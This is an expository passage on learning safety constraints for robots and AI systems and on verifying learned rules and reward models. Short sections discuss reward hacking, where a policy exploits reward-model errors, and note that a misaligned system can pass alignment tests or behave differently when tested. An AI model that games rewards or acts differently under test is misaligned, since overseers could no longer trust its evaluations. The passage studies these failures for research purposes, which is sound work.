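The argument holds for every linear limit at once, and the learner doesn't need the values of w or b. Any policy whose features lie in the convex hull of the demonstrations' features, which is the set of all their weighted averages, is therefore safe.

Suppose the two features are the minutes per hour that a robot spends close to people and the minutes per hour that it moves faster than walking speed. Three demonstrations have features (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 4), so their convex hull is a triangle. A policy with features (3, 1) is safe because its features are an average of the demonstrations' features, with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A policy with features (5, 3) lies outside the triangle, so the method rejects it. This is a mistake if the true limits are 6 and 4 minutes, since the policy is then safe. But the demonstrations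 are also consistent with the limit 2f₁ + 3f₂ ≤ 12, which the policy violates with a value of 19. Lindner and colleagues prove that some such limit exists for every policy outside the hull, so the same demonstrations cannot guarantee that any larger set is safe.

The guarantee covers only expected totals, so a robot that averages three minutes a day near people may spend half an hour near them on one day in ten. The guarantee can still enforce a ban, because if every demonstration has zero collisions, so does every policy in the hull. The features also have to describe the danger. If one demonstration passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average position is at the obstacle, and a hull built from positions alone would accept a policy that drives into it.

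Checking whether a policy lies in the hull is a linear program with one unknown weight per demonstration, so it takes polynomial time in any dimension. Lindner and colleagues instead compute the hull's faces and pass them as constraints to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The number of faces can grow exponentially with the number of features, so they suggest approximating the hull when it has very many faces.

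The number of demonstrations is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each of d features has its own upper limit, and the learner sees one policy with all features at zero and d policies that each push one feature to its limit. The hull then fills 1/d! of the safe region, which is half of it for two features but less than a three-millionth for ten. To recover the whole region, the learner must see all 2ᵈ corners. Lindner and colleagues bound how long this takes when every demonstration is optimal for a randomly drawn linear reward and new tasks come from the same distribution. If the region has V corners, then with probability at least 1 − δ the hull costs nothing on a new task after

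ln(δ/V) / ln(1 − δ/V)

demonstrations. For δ = 0.05, this is 349 demonstrations for the four corners of a rectangle and about 203,000 for the 1,024 corners of a ten-dimensional box.

With yes-or-no features of single behaviours, the method learns almost nothing. Each behaviour is then a corner of a cube, and no corner is an average of other corners, so the hull accepts only behaviours identical to a demonstration. The method doesn't contradict the hardness of learning intersections because, although the hull never accepts an unsafe behaviour, it may reject nearly all the safe ones.

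Lindner and colleagues tested the method on small grids, where a robot could visit certain cells only a limited number of times, and on a simulated road junction. The policies it found in the hull were safe in both. The comparison methods inferred a reward from the same demonstrations, and the resulting policies often broke the limits. At the junction, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. The limits it learned from left and right turns also kept the car safe when it had to drive straight on. The optimizer sometimes found no policy inside the hull. The car then fell back on a controller that waited before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward.

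All the demonstrations came from optimised simulated drivers and obeyed the limits. With human drivers, a single unsafe demonstration could enlarge the hull into the unsafe region. The developer would also have to estimate each driver's averages from recordings. For ten limits, 200 drivers and costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 99% confidence that every violation stays below 0.05 if there are about 2,440 recordings per driver, or nearly half a million in total.

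### What safe demonstrations leave open

A learner can infer more from a safe demonstration if it knows the demonstrator's goal. If someone who wants the shortest route takes a detour, every shorter route probably breaks some rule. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm assumes that the learner knows the cost function the demonstrator minimises and how the robot moves. It generates trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstration and treats each one as unsafe.

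In one example, a robot crosses a grid of 25 cells, some of them forbidden. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations visit all but eight cells, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. Adding the shorter routes cuts these to three. At least one of two remaining cells is forbidden, but every informative shorter route passes through both, so no demonstration of this kind can show which are forbidden.

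Chou and colleagues use integer programming to find a forbidden set that fits the demonstrations, requiring that each shorter route contain at least one forbidden cell. Given a list of these routes, the learner can find the cells that are certainly forbidden without integer programming. A cell is certainly forbidden exactly when it is the only unvisited cell on some shorter route. Otherwise, the learner could explain why every shorter route was avoided by forbidding all the other unvisited cells. Finding the smallest forbidden set is much harder because it is the hitting set problem again, with routes in place of incident reports. Generating the routes is a separate planning problem, which Chou and colleagues handle by random sampling.

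Some of the unsafe region stays unknown however many demonstrations the learner sees. Chou and colleagues prove that if the robot moves at most a distance Δ per step, the learner can be certain only about unsafe points within Δ of the region's edge. To get further inside, a trajectory must first land on another unsafe point, and the learner can't tell which point made the trajectory unsafe. A robot that has to stay out of the region only needs to know the whole edge, but demonstrations may not reveal all of it. For example, where people walk straight along a wall, no shorter route exists, so their routes give no evidence that the wall is there.

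The method of Chou and colleagues errs in the opposite direction from the convex hull, which contains only behaviours that are certainly safe. It finds only points that are certainly unsafe, so a robot that avoided just those points could still enter the rest of the unsafe region. The inference also depends on people coming close to minimizing the objective. In a driving simulator with human drivers, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its objective value was at least 10% lower than the demonstration's, and the learned region was less accurate than in any of their other experiments.

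### Demonstrations from several tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that the learner knows each task's reward, but allows much more flexible constraints, including neural networks. With a single task, such a learner tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. If a person demonstrates making toast and never goes near the sink, a constraint that forbids going near the sink fits the demonstration. A demonstration of washing dishes rules this constraint out. Breaking a plate might save time on both tasks, but neither demonstrator does it, so the learner still forbids it.

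The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. For each task, find the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint.
2. Choose a new constraint from the class, one that the policies found so far violate as much as possible compared with the experts.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, one of the learned constraints yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe under the true constraint. This guarantee doesn't extend to a new task, because the learned constraint may differ from the true one in places that neither policy visits. To identify an arbitrary linear constraint on a table of states and actions, they require one suitably different expert policy per table entry, which is 400 policies for 100 states and four actions. For each policy, the expert must also have been able to earn more without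 the constraint. By the same count, a constraint on ten known features requires only about ten policies.

The approach takes a lot of computation because every round requires solving a constrained reinforcement learning problem for every task, and each problem takes repeated training runs. But it avoids the problem of the shortcut worth 1 or 10 points, because it scales the penalty separately for each task.

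Kim and colleagues object that the convex hull forces a robot to replay old behaviour, so it may do badly on any new task. This is true when the features record every state and action. With only a few summary features, many different policies have the same feature averages, which is why the simulated car could drive straight ahead even though it had seen only turns.

### Corrections and rankings

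People can also correct a robot while it is acting. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a person watches the robot and occasionally gives a direction, such as "left", without saying how far. The robot's task and dynamics are known, and its safety limit is a weighted sum of known features with r unknown weights. The method assumes that each correction improves a score that combines task performance with distance from the true limit. Each correction then gives two linear inequalities that the true weights must satisfy, and the learner discards all weights that violate either one.

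How much of the region a correction removes depends on the weights the robot was using. Weights near the edge of the remaining region may lead to a tiny cut, so the robot should use weights near the centre. Computing the region's exact centre of mass can be #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Xie and colleagues instead use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, which a convex program finds efficiently. Each correction then removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, where r is the number of weights. If the weights start between −1 and 1 and the acceptable ones include a ball of radius 0.1, this limits the number of corrections to 7 for two weights and 276 for ten. In their tests, which included a robot arm that carried and poured water, people needed tens of corrections.

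If no weights remain, the method reports that its features can't express the person's limit. This conclusion can be wrong because the assumption holds for a person's average correction, but the algorithm rules out weights after each individual correction. A single careless "left" can therefore permanently rule out the true weights.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) asks people to sort demonstrations into ranked groups such as good, bad and very bad. In one experiment, the three groups had 60 demonstrations each. Every pair from different groups counts as a Bradley-Terry comparison, so 180 judgments produce 10,800 comparisons. These are far from independent, since one misplaced demonstration affects 120 of them. People also estimate roughly how large the gaps between groups are relative to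 each other, because the ordinary Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish the severity of a scratched table from that of an injured person when both lose every comparison.

The learner then searches for penalties by random sampling. It repeatedly proposes a small change, such as switching a feature's penalty on or off, and usually keeps the change if it makes the rankings more probable. On two simulated walking robots, this search took six to seven times less computation than an earlier method, because it never trains a new policy while the earlier method retrains one in every round. It also located the limit far more accurately, but the two methods were given unequal data. Papadimitriou and Brown gave their own method 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, while the earlier method received 200 that were all labelled good, although some broke the limit. They give no bound on how many sampling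 steps the search needs.

Their method learns penalties, which a large enough reward can outweigh, and it must be given the rest of the reward in advance. If r₁ is the unknown task reward and r₂ the penalty, comparisons depend only on the sum r₁ + r₂, so they can't show how much comes from each. Comparisons also can't establish a strict limit. If people reject a near miss that would save five minutes, its penalty must be worth more than five minutes. If they also reject it for larger savings, this lower bound rises, but no finite number of comparisons can distinguish a very large penalty from a ban.

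One remedy is to ask about safety separately. A method that Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues published in 2025 fits a reward model to preferences about which response is more helpful, and a cost model to separate preferences about which is less harmful. Training then maximises the reward under a cost limit deliberately stricter than the real one, and a statistical test on separate data decides whether to accept the policy. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a policy that breaks the real limit is at most a value the developer chooses. The test needs no further human judgments, because the cost model scores the responses. If costs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 4,600 responses are enough to estimate the average cost to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. But the guarantee concerns the average cost according to the fitted model, so it doesn't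 cover harm that the model fails to detect.

### When one kind of error matters more

Agnostic learning counts every error equally. For a safety rule, calling an unsafe behaviour safe is usually much worse than the reverse. Adam Kalai, Varun Kanade and Yishay Mansour studied this case in 2009. A one-sided learner must meet two conditions:

- it calls an unsafe behaviour safe with probability at most ε;
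- it rejects safe behaviours at most ε more often than the best rule in the class that never accepts an unsafe one.

Without the second condition, a rule that rejects everything would qualify.

One-sided learning is never much harder than agnostic learning, because a developer with an agnostic learner can weight each unsafe example, say, 100 times as heavily as a safe one. Any rule with a low weighted error will then rarely accept unsafe behaviours.

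It can also be far easier. Suppose a rule accepts a behaviour if at least one of several safeguards is present, such as a cage around the robot or a person at the stop button. The elimination method for the three lists works here too, deleting every candidate safeguard that was present in an unsafe behaviour. The best rule that never accepts an unsafe behaviour can't contain a deleted safeguard, so the learned rule accepts everything the best rule accepts. With 20 candidates, the finite-class bound guarantees that about 370 examples keep the first kind of error below 5% with 99% confidence. Agnostic learning of the same rules is NP-hard, even if the learner may answer with a halfspace. This follows from Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues' result on single ANDs, because swapping the two labels turns an OR into an AND.

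The advantage disappears if the rule instead requires a behaviour to pass every check on a list. Pitt and Valiant proved, in their work on rules with several lists, that it is hard to find one list that accepts many safe behaviours and almost no unsafe ones.

If the lattice problem is hard, then even a single halfspace is hard to learn with one-sided error. Suppose the safe region is defined by k linear limits. Every unsafe behaviour violates at least one limit, so some limit is violated by at least 1/k of the unsafe behaviours, and no safe behaviour violates it. An efficient learner that avoids false alarms could therefore find a rule that flags about 1/k of the unsafe behaviours and almost no safe ones. Repeating this on the behaviours not yet flagged, about k·ln(1/ε) times in all, would flag all but a fraction of about ε of the unsafe ones. This would efficiently learn an intersection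 of k halfspaces, which Klivans and Sherstov rule out under the same assumption when k is nᶜ. Swapping the labels turns a halfspace into another halfspace, so it is just as hard to learn one while avoiding missed unsafe behaviours instead of false alarms.

Kalai, Kanade and Mansour avoid this problem by assuming a well-behaved distribution and letting the learner answer "don't know". Their algorithm for halfspaces makes almost no false positives or false negatives on the cases it decides. A robot could treat "don't know" as a reason to stop and ask.

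As with the three lists, wrong labels can make the learner delete a safeguard it should keep. If people mislabel 1% of safe behaviours as unsafe, a real safeguard that appears in 500 safe behaviours has less than a 1% chance of being kept. A developer can keep safeguards that appear in only a few behaviours labelled unsafe, but some of those labels may be correct.

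## Checking a learned reward or safety rule

After fitting a reward model or safety rule, a developer still has to check whether it matches what people meant. She has to check separately whether her system follows it, since a system can follow a mistaken rule perfectly. Customers and regulators may want to confirm both without collecting as much data as she did.

### Random testing

The simplest check draws cases at random from a distribution D, asks people about each one and counts the rule's errors. If the rule is wrong with probability p on each independent case, n tests find no error with probability at most exp(−pn), as in the derivation of the finite-class bound. This is no larger than δ as soon as

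n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p.

For δ = 0.05, 300 tests without an error rule out an error rate of 1%, but ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million tests. At a minute per judgment, that is 50,000 hours, or 25 years of one person's work. If the tests find one error, the developer needs about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same claim. The formula also applies to a policy, with p as the rate at which the policy breaks a rule.

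The size of the hypothesis class doesn't appear in the bound because the developer fixes the rule before testing it, so a reward with ten weights and a network with seven billion parameters need the same number of tests. If she tests 100 candidate rules on the same cases and keeps one that passes, she has to divide δ by 100, which raises the number of tests from 3 million to 7.6 million. If she revises a rule after seeing its errors, she needs new cases to test the revised rule.

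Labelling errors are a bigger problem at such low rates. If people mislabel 1% of cases, even a perfect rule will disagree with about 30,000 of the 3 million labels. People can recheck the cases where a learned rule disagrees with the label, but that won't reveal cases where the labeller and the rule made the same mistake.

### What optimisation does to the guarantee

Passing a test on the starting model's responses is weak evidence that a reward model will correctly score the responses of a policy trained against it, because training changes the distribution of responses. For example, a reward model might correctly give ordinary responses a score of 0 but give a rare, harmful kind a score of 10. If the starting model produces the harmful kind once in ten million responses, there is a 74% chance that 3 million test responses include none. Training with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.5 multiplies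 the odds of the harmful kind by exp(10/0.5), or about 485 million, so the trained policy produces it 98% of the time.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for any fixed error rate above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model can stay within that error rate and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy earns far less true reward than the best one. Adding a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem in general. A low enough error rate does guarantee low regret, but how low it has to be depends on the data distribution.

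Coverage gives a rough idea of how low the error rate must be before training. If training makes no response more than C times as likely, the error rate rises by at most a factor of C. To guarantee a rate of at most one in a million after training with C = 1,000, the developer would have to show beforehand that the rate is at most one in a billion, which takes 3 billion tests with no errors. Testing the trained policy's own responses takes far fewer tests, but the developer has to repeat them after every further round of training.

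Another option is to keep the reward model up to date during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it after every few policy updates and gives more weight to comparisons of responses that the current policy has made more likely. This method outperformed baselines in summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't help with kinds of response that are missing from the data, such as the harmful one in the example.

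The choice of test responses also matters in practice. In the experiments of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), reward models that were accurate on responses from other sources but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking, where the policy's score rises without a matching gain in true reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends monitoring examples with extreme rewards during training. In the example, this would catch the harmful response the first time the policy produced it, because that response would have the highest reward.

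### Value alignment verification

A tester who can make assumptions about a system may need far fewer questions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a test, like a driving test, that establishes whether a robot shares the tester's values. They call a robot ε-aligned if, from every starting state, its policy earns within ε of the highest possible total reward under the tester's reward function.

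Their main assumption is that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action that is optimal for some reward function. Suppose that this reward and the tester's are linear in the same features. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected feature totals, with later steps counting for less, when the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the tester's best policy. A robot with weights w′ is exactly aligned if

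w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every best action a and every worse action b. These are halfspace conditions, like those from comparisons, and linear programming can remove the redundant ones. In a small grid world with a goal, open ground and water, two comparisons are enough to test any rational robot. The tester asks whether it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more open ground, and whether it prefers open ground to water.

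Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can build environments freely can use two questions to establish ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and the same true reward, even if the reward isn't linear. She rescales her rewards so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has 1. In each test environment, the robot can stay in its current state forever or take a gamble, which moves it permanently to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst.

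Let γ be the discount factor, which multiplies the weight given to reward at each successive step, and let τ = ε(1 − γ)/2. For a state with reward r, the gamble has α = r − τ in the first environment and α = r + τ in the second (cut off at 0 and 1). A robot with the tester's values can stay everywhere in the first environment and gamble everywhere in the second. Any robot that does both must value every state within τ of the tester's value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, τ is 0.01, so for a state worth 0.6 the robot must refuse a 59% chance of the best state and accept a 61% chance. An error of at most τ per step changes the total reward of any policy by at most τ/(1 − γ) = ε/2. The robot could overrate its own policy by ε/2 and underrate the best one by ε/2, so it loses at most ε compared with the best policy.

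Each of the two "questions" asks for a complete policy, so with 1,000 states the tester has to look at 1,996 choices. The test is also stricter than necessary, because a robot that overvalues a single state by slightly more than τ fails even though it never loses much more than ε/2. The proof divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that is indifferent between all states. Every policy is optimal for such a robot, so it could pass the test and then do anything.

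The assumptions are hard to meet outside small models. A chatbot's states would be texts, and nobody can list them all, assign each an exact reward or build a world with the required gambles. The robot's reward function must also be the same in testing and in use, which rules out systems that behave differently in test environments.

Without the rationality assumption, a tester who sees only actions can't establish exact alignment with any finite number of questions. A robot that takes a wrong action 1% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of acting correctly there 100 times in a row. The probability of passing the whole test is a product of such probabilities, so the bound for random testing applies again. Brown and colleagues suggest ways to choose informative states, but a misaligned robot can still pass these tests.

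A human tester usually can't write down her own reward function, so the test must be built from her comparisons. In a driving simulator where a program replaced the human, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them used only six questions. In a pilot study with real human preferences, accuracy was 72%.

### Proving that a system obeys a rule

If the rule is an automaton or a temporal formula, a model checker can prove that a system obeys it. Suppose the warehouse robot's controller has three modes: driving, braking and parked. An alarm switches it from driving to braking, the robot rolls for one more step and parks, and a reset lets it drive again. The model checker pairs each mode with a state of the alarm rule's automaton and explores every reachable pair, at most nine in all. From "driving, normal" an alarm leads to "braking, alarmed", and the extra step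 then leads to "parked, violated", so the checker returns the trace "alarm, move" as a counterexample. If the developer makes the robot park at once, the search finds only "driving, normal" and "parked, alarmed", which proves that no trace of the controller, however long, breaks the rule.

For an automaton with k states and a system with N states, the search takes time proportional to N·k. For temporal formulas, the time depends on the logic. Aravinda Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in the 1980s that checking LTL formulas is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. But Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli found an algorithm that takes time exponential in the length of the formula but only linear in the size of the system. This is usually acceptable for a learned formula, since the learner looks for a short one. Checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to N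 times the formula's length, so CTL is easier to check than LTL, even though it can be harder to fit.

| Form of the learned rule | What the check establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton with k states | A system with N states obeys it | About N·k steps |
| CTL formula with k symbols | A system with N states obeys it | About N·k steps |
| LTL formula with k symbols | A system with N states obeys it | N times an exponential in k |
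| Linear limits on average features | A policy in a system with N states obeys them | Polynomial in N |
| Network of rectified linear units | Its output stays above a threshold in a region | Finding a violation is NP-complete |

The main obstacle is the number of states, N, which grows exponentially with the number of components. Twenty robots with three modes each have about 3.5 billion joint states, and a controller with 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰. Model checkers have ways to handle many states at once, but these don't always work.

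A model checker does not test whether the rule is correct. The first automaton that L\* proposed for the alarm rule allows everything, so every controller passes a check against it. The proof also covers only a model of the robot, and a real robot may skid after its controller has stopped the motors. Automata make it easier to look for errors in the rule. If two teams learn a rule separately, the same kind of search finds a shortest trace on which their automata differ, and a person can then say which automaton classifies it correctly.

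For a neural network, the usual task is to prove that the output stays above some threshold for every input in a region. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof that finding a violation is NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in this proof and showed that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer.

A short construction shows why. Take a logical formula that joins conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" with "and", and let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. For this condition, the network has a unit that outputs

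max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃),

which for inputs of 0 or 1 is zero exactly when the condition holds. For each variable, two more units compute |x − 1/2|, and 1/2 − |x − 1/2| is zero only if x is 0 or 1. The network adds up all these terms. Its output reaches zero exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so proving that the output is always positive means proving that no such assignment exists.

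An exact algorithm can check every pattern of active and inactive units. The network is linear for each pattern, so linear programming can find its lowest output. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) patterns. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoided checking most of them and proved properties of networks of this size for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Reward models with billions of parameters are far larger. They also tend to use smooth activation functions, and for some of these nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide the question. Faster methods compute a lower bound on the output instead. Like the convex hull of safe demonstrations, they are conservative and may fail to prove a true property.

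Even a successful proof would only relate the inputs to the network's score. If the score doesn't reflect safety, a guarantee that it stays high is of little use. For text, the developer would also need to define the prompts that the proof should cover mathematically, rather than with a phrase like "all requests for dangerous instructions".

A developer can check each output as the system produces it, instead of proving anything in advance. With the alarm automaton, this takes one table lookup per event. For language models, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that some models have harmful prompts that no efficient external filter can tell from harmless ones. It proves the same for harmful outputs in some settings.

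### When checking takes less data than learning

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) ask whether a customer who buys a learned rule can confirm its quality with fewer labels than learning it would take. They point out that proof that the company ran its training program correctly doesn't show that the rule is good, because the company may have used skewed data or the training may have gone badly.

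If some rule in the class is known to fit the data perfectly, checking a proposed rule can take fewer labels than learning one. The customer needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to measure the proposed rule's error, whereas learning takes at least on the order of d/ε labels, where d is the VC dimension of the class and can be arbitrarily large.

In the agnostic case, measuring the error isn't enough. A rule that errs on 15% of cases may be nearly the best in its class or far from it, and finding out can take about as many labels as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the customer, called the verifier, question the company, called the prover. They require two things, each with high probability:

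- an honest prover gets the verifier to accept a rule whose error is close to the lowest in the class;
- no dishonest prover, however much computing power it has, gets her to accept a rule that isn't.

For example, suppose every rule in the class calls a robot's movement unsafe above some speed limit. The company proposes a limit of 1.5 metres per second, and the customer measures an error of 20%. The company points out that in 10% of cases people call a movement below 1.5 unsafe, and in another 10% they call a movement above 1.5 safe. A lower limit would still get the whole second group wrong, and a higher limit would still get the whole first group wrong. So every limit errs on at least 10% of cases, and the proposed limit's error is at most twice the lowest possible. To verify this, the customer only has to check the two percentages.

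Verifying takes fewer labels than learning when there are many limits, such as a separate one for each of d zones. Learning the limits takes a number of labels proportional to d, while verifying them to within the same factor of two takes only about √d. With 10,000 zones, that is about 100 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The customer needs fewer labels because she tests whether the whole list matches her sample instead of checking each zone's percentages separately. Testing a sample against a fully specified distribution over d outcomes takes only about √d draws. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) finds a similarly close link between verifying learned rules and testing distributions in more general settings.

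Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that the number of examples can't be reduced much further. For every class, a verifier who relies on random labelled examples needs at least order √d/ε² of them. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which verifying a rule takes about as many examples as learning one, because the verifier has to find out which half of all possible cases occurs least often.

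### Making the company do the labelling

The customer can also have the company label cases for her. She sends it unlabelled cases and mixes in some whose labels she already knows. The company can't tell which ones she knows, so the formula for random testing applies, and 300 known cases give her a 95% chance of catching the company if it falsifies 1% of its answers.

This can save computing time as well as labels. Goldwasser and colleagues use it to run a learning algorithm that needs answers to chosen questions, even though the verifier has only random examples. When all inputs are equally likely, the verifier can then check parity rules in polynomial time, even if no parity rule fits every label. Nobody knows how to learn such rules that fast from random noisy examples alone. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of examples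 the verifier needs, so that it no longer grows with the number of features.

They also show that if the honest prover has unlimited computing power, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes-or-no rules. This result doesn't contradict Mutreja and Shafer's bound, because it assumes that every case has one fixed label, which the prover can look up. The bound is proved using cases with random labels, and human answers also vary.

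An auditor often wants to confirm a figure, such as a claim that 5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) divides this work between the auditor and the company. Let g be the gap between the error she tolerates and the error she must detect. If she accepts a claim that is off by one percentage point and must reject one that is off by two, g is 0.01. Ignoring constants, she draws about 1/g² = 10,000 prompts, the company scores the answers, and she checks that the average matches the claim. She then rescores about 1/g = 100 of the answers herself. She can't draw many fewer prompts unless the true rate is close to 0 or 1, or she can generate the prompts with a program whose random inputs she controls.

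Disagreement about what counts as harmful limits this method. If the auditor and the company disagree on a fraction κ of yes-or-no labels, the protocol works only when g is greater than 2κ. When g = 0.1, raising κ from 0 to 0.04 increases the auditor's share from about 10 answers to 250. In the earlier retest of chatbot comparisons, people contradicted their own answers 32% of the time. If the auditor and the company disagreed that often, g would have to exceed 0.64, which is too large for the audit to be useful.

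### Published certificates and competing provers

Interactive proofs require the company to answer every customer's questions. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, replace this exchange with a certificate that the company publishes once. Their method covers algorithms that learn by asking for averages over the data, as gradient descent does. Training a linear reward with 1,000 weights for 1,000 gradient steps takes k = 1,000,000 averages. Each step depends on the answers to the previous ones, which makes overfitting easier, so the best known learning methods need a sample whose size grows with √k, which is 1,000 here. The certificate lists all the answers in advance, so a customer can check them against a single sample whose size grows only with ln k, which is about 14.

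The customer uses her own data, which may come from a different distribution than the company's. If the certificate passes, with high probability the result is as valid for her distribution as if she had run the algorithm on it herself. The result can still be poor if the algorithm is. She also has to repeat the algorithm's steps, so she saves data but little computing time.

A checker can do even better with the help of two parties who have opposing interests, if at least one is honest. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), the checker has to choose the better of two models. She draws sample cases and asks both parties for the correct labels and the models' outputs. If their answers differ, she looks up one disputed value herself and from then on believes whichever party was right, so she needs to look up at most one label.

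With a more elaborate protocol, the checker can choose between two models that are both almost always right, such as one that errs once in a billion cases and one that errs twice. She still does little work, but the honest party may need exponential time. Canetti and colleagues show that this exponential time is unavoidable in general, even if everyone can inspect the models' code, because such a protocol could solve satisfiability problems. The protocol also assumes that the checker's single lookup is correct. If the lookup is a human judgment and the person is wrong, the checker will believe the dishonest party about everything else.
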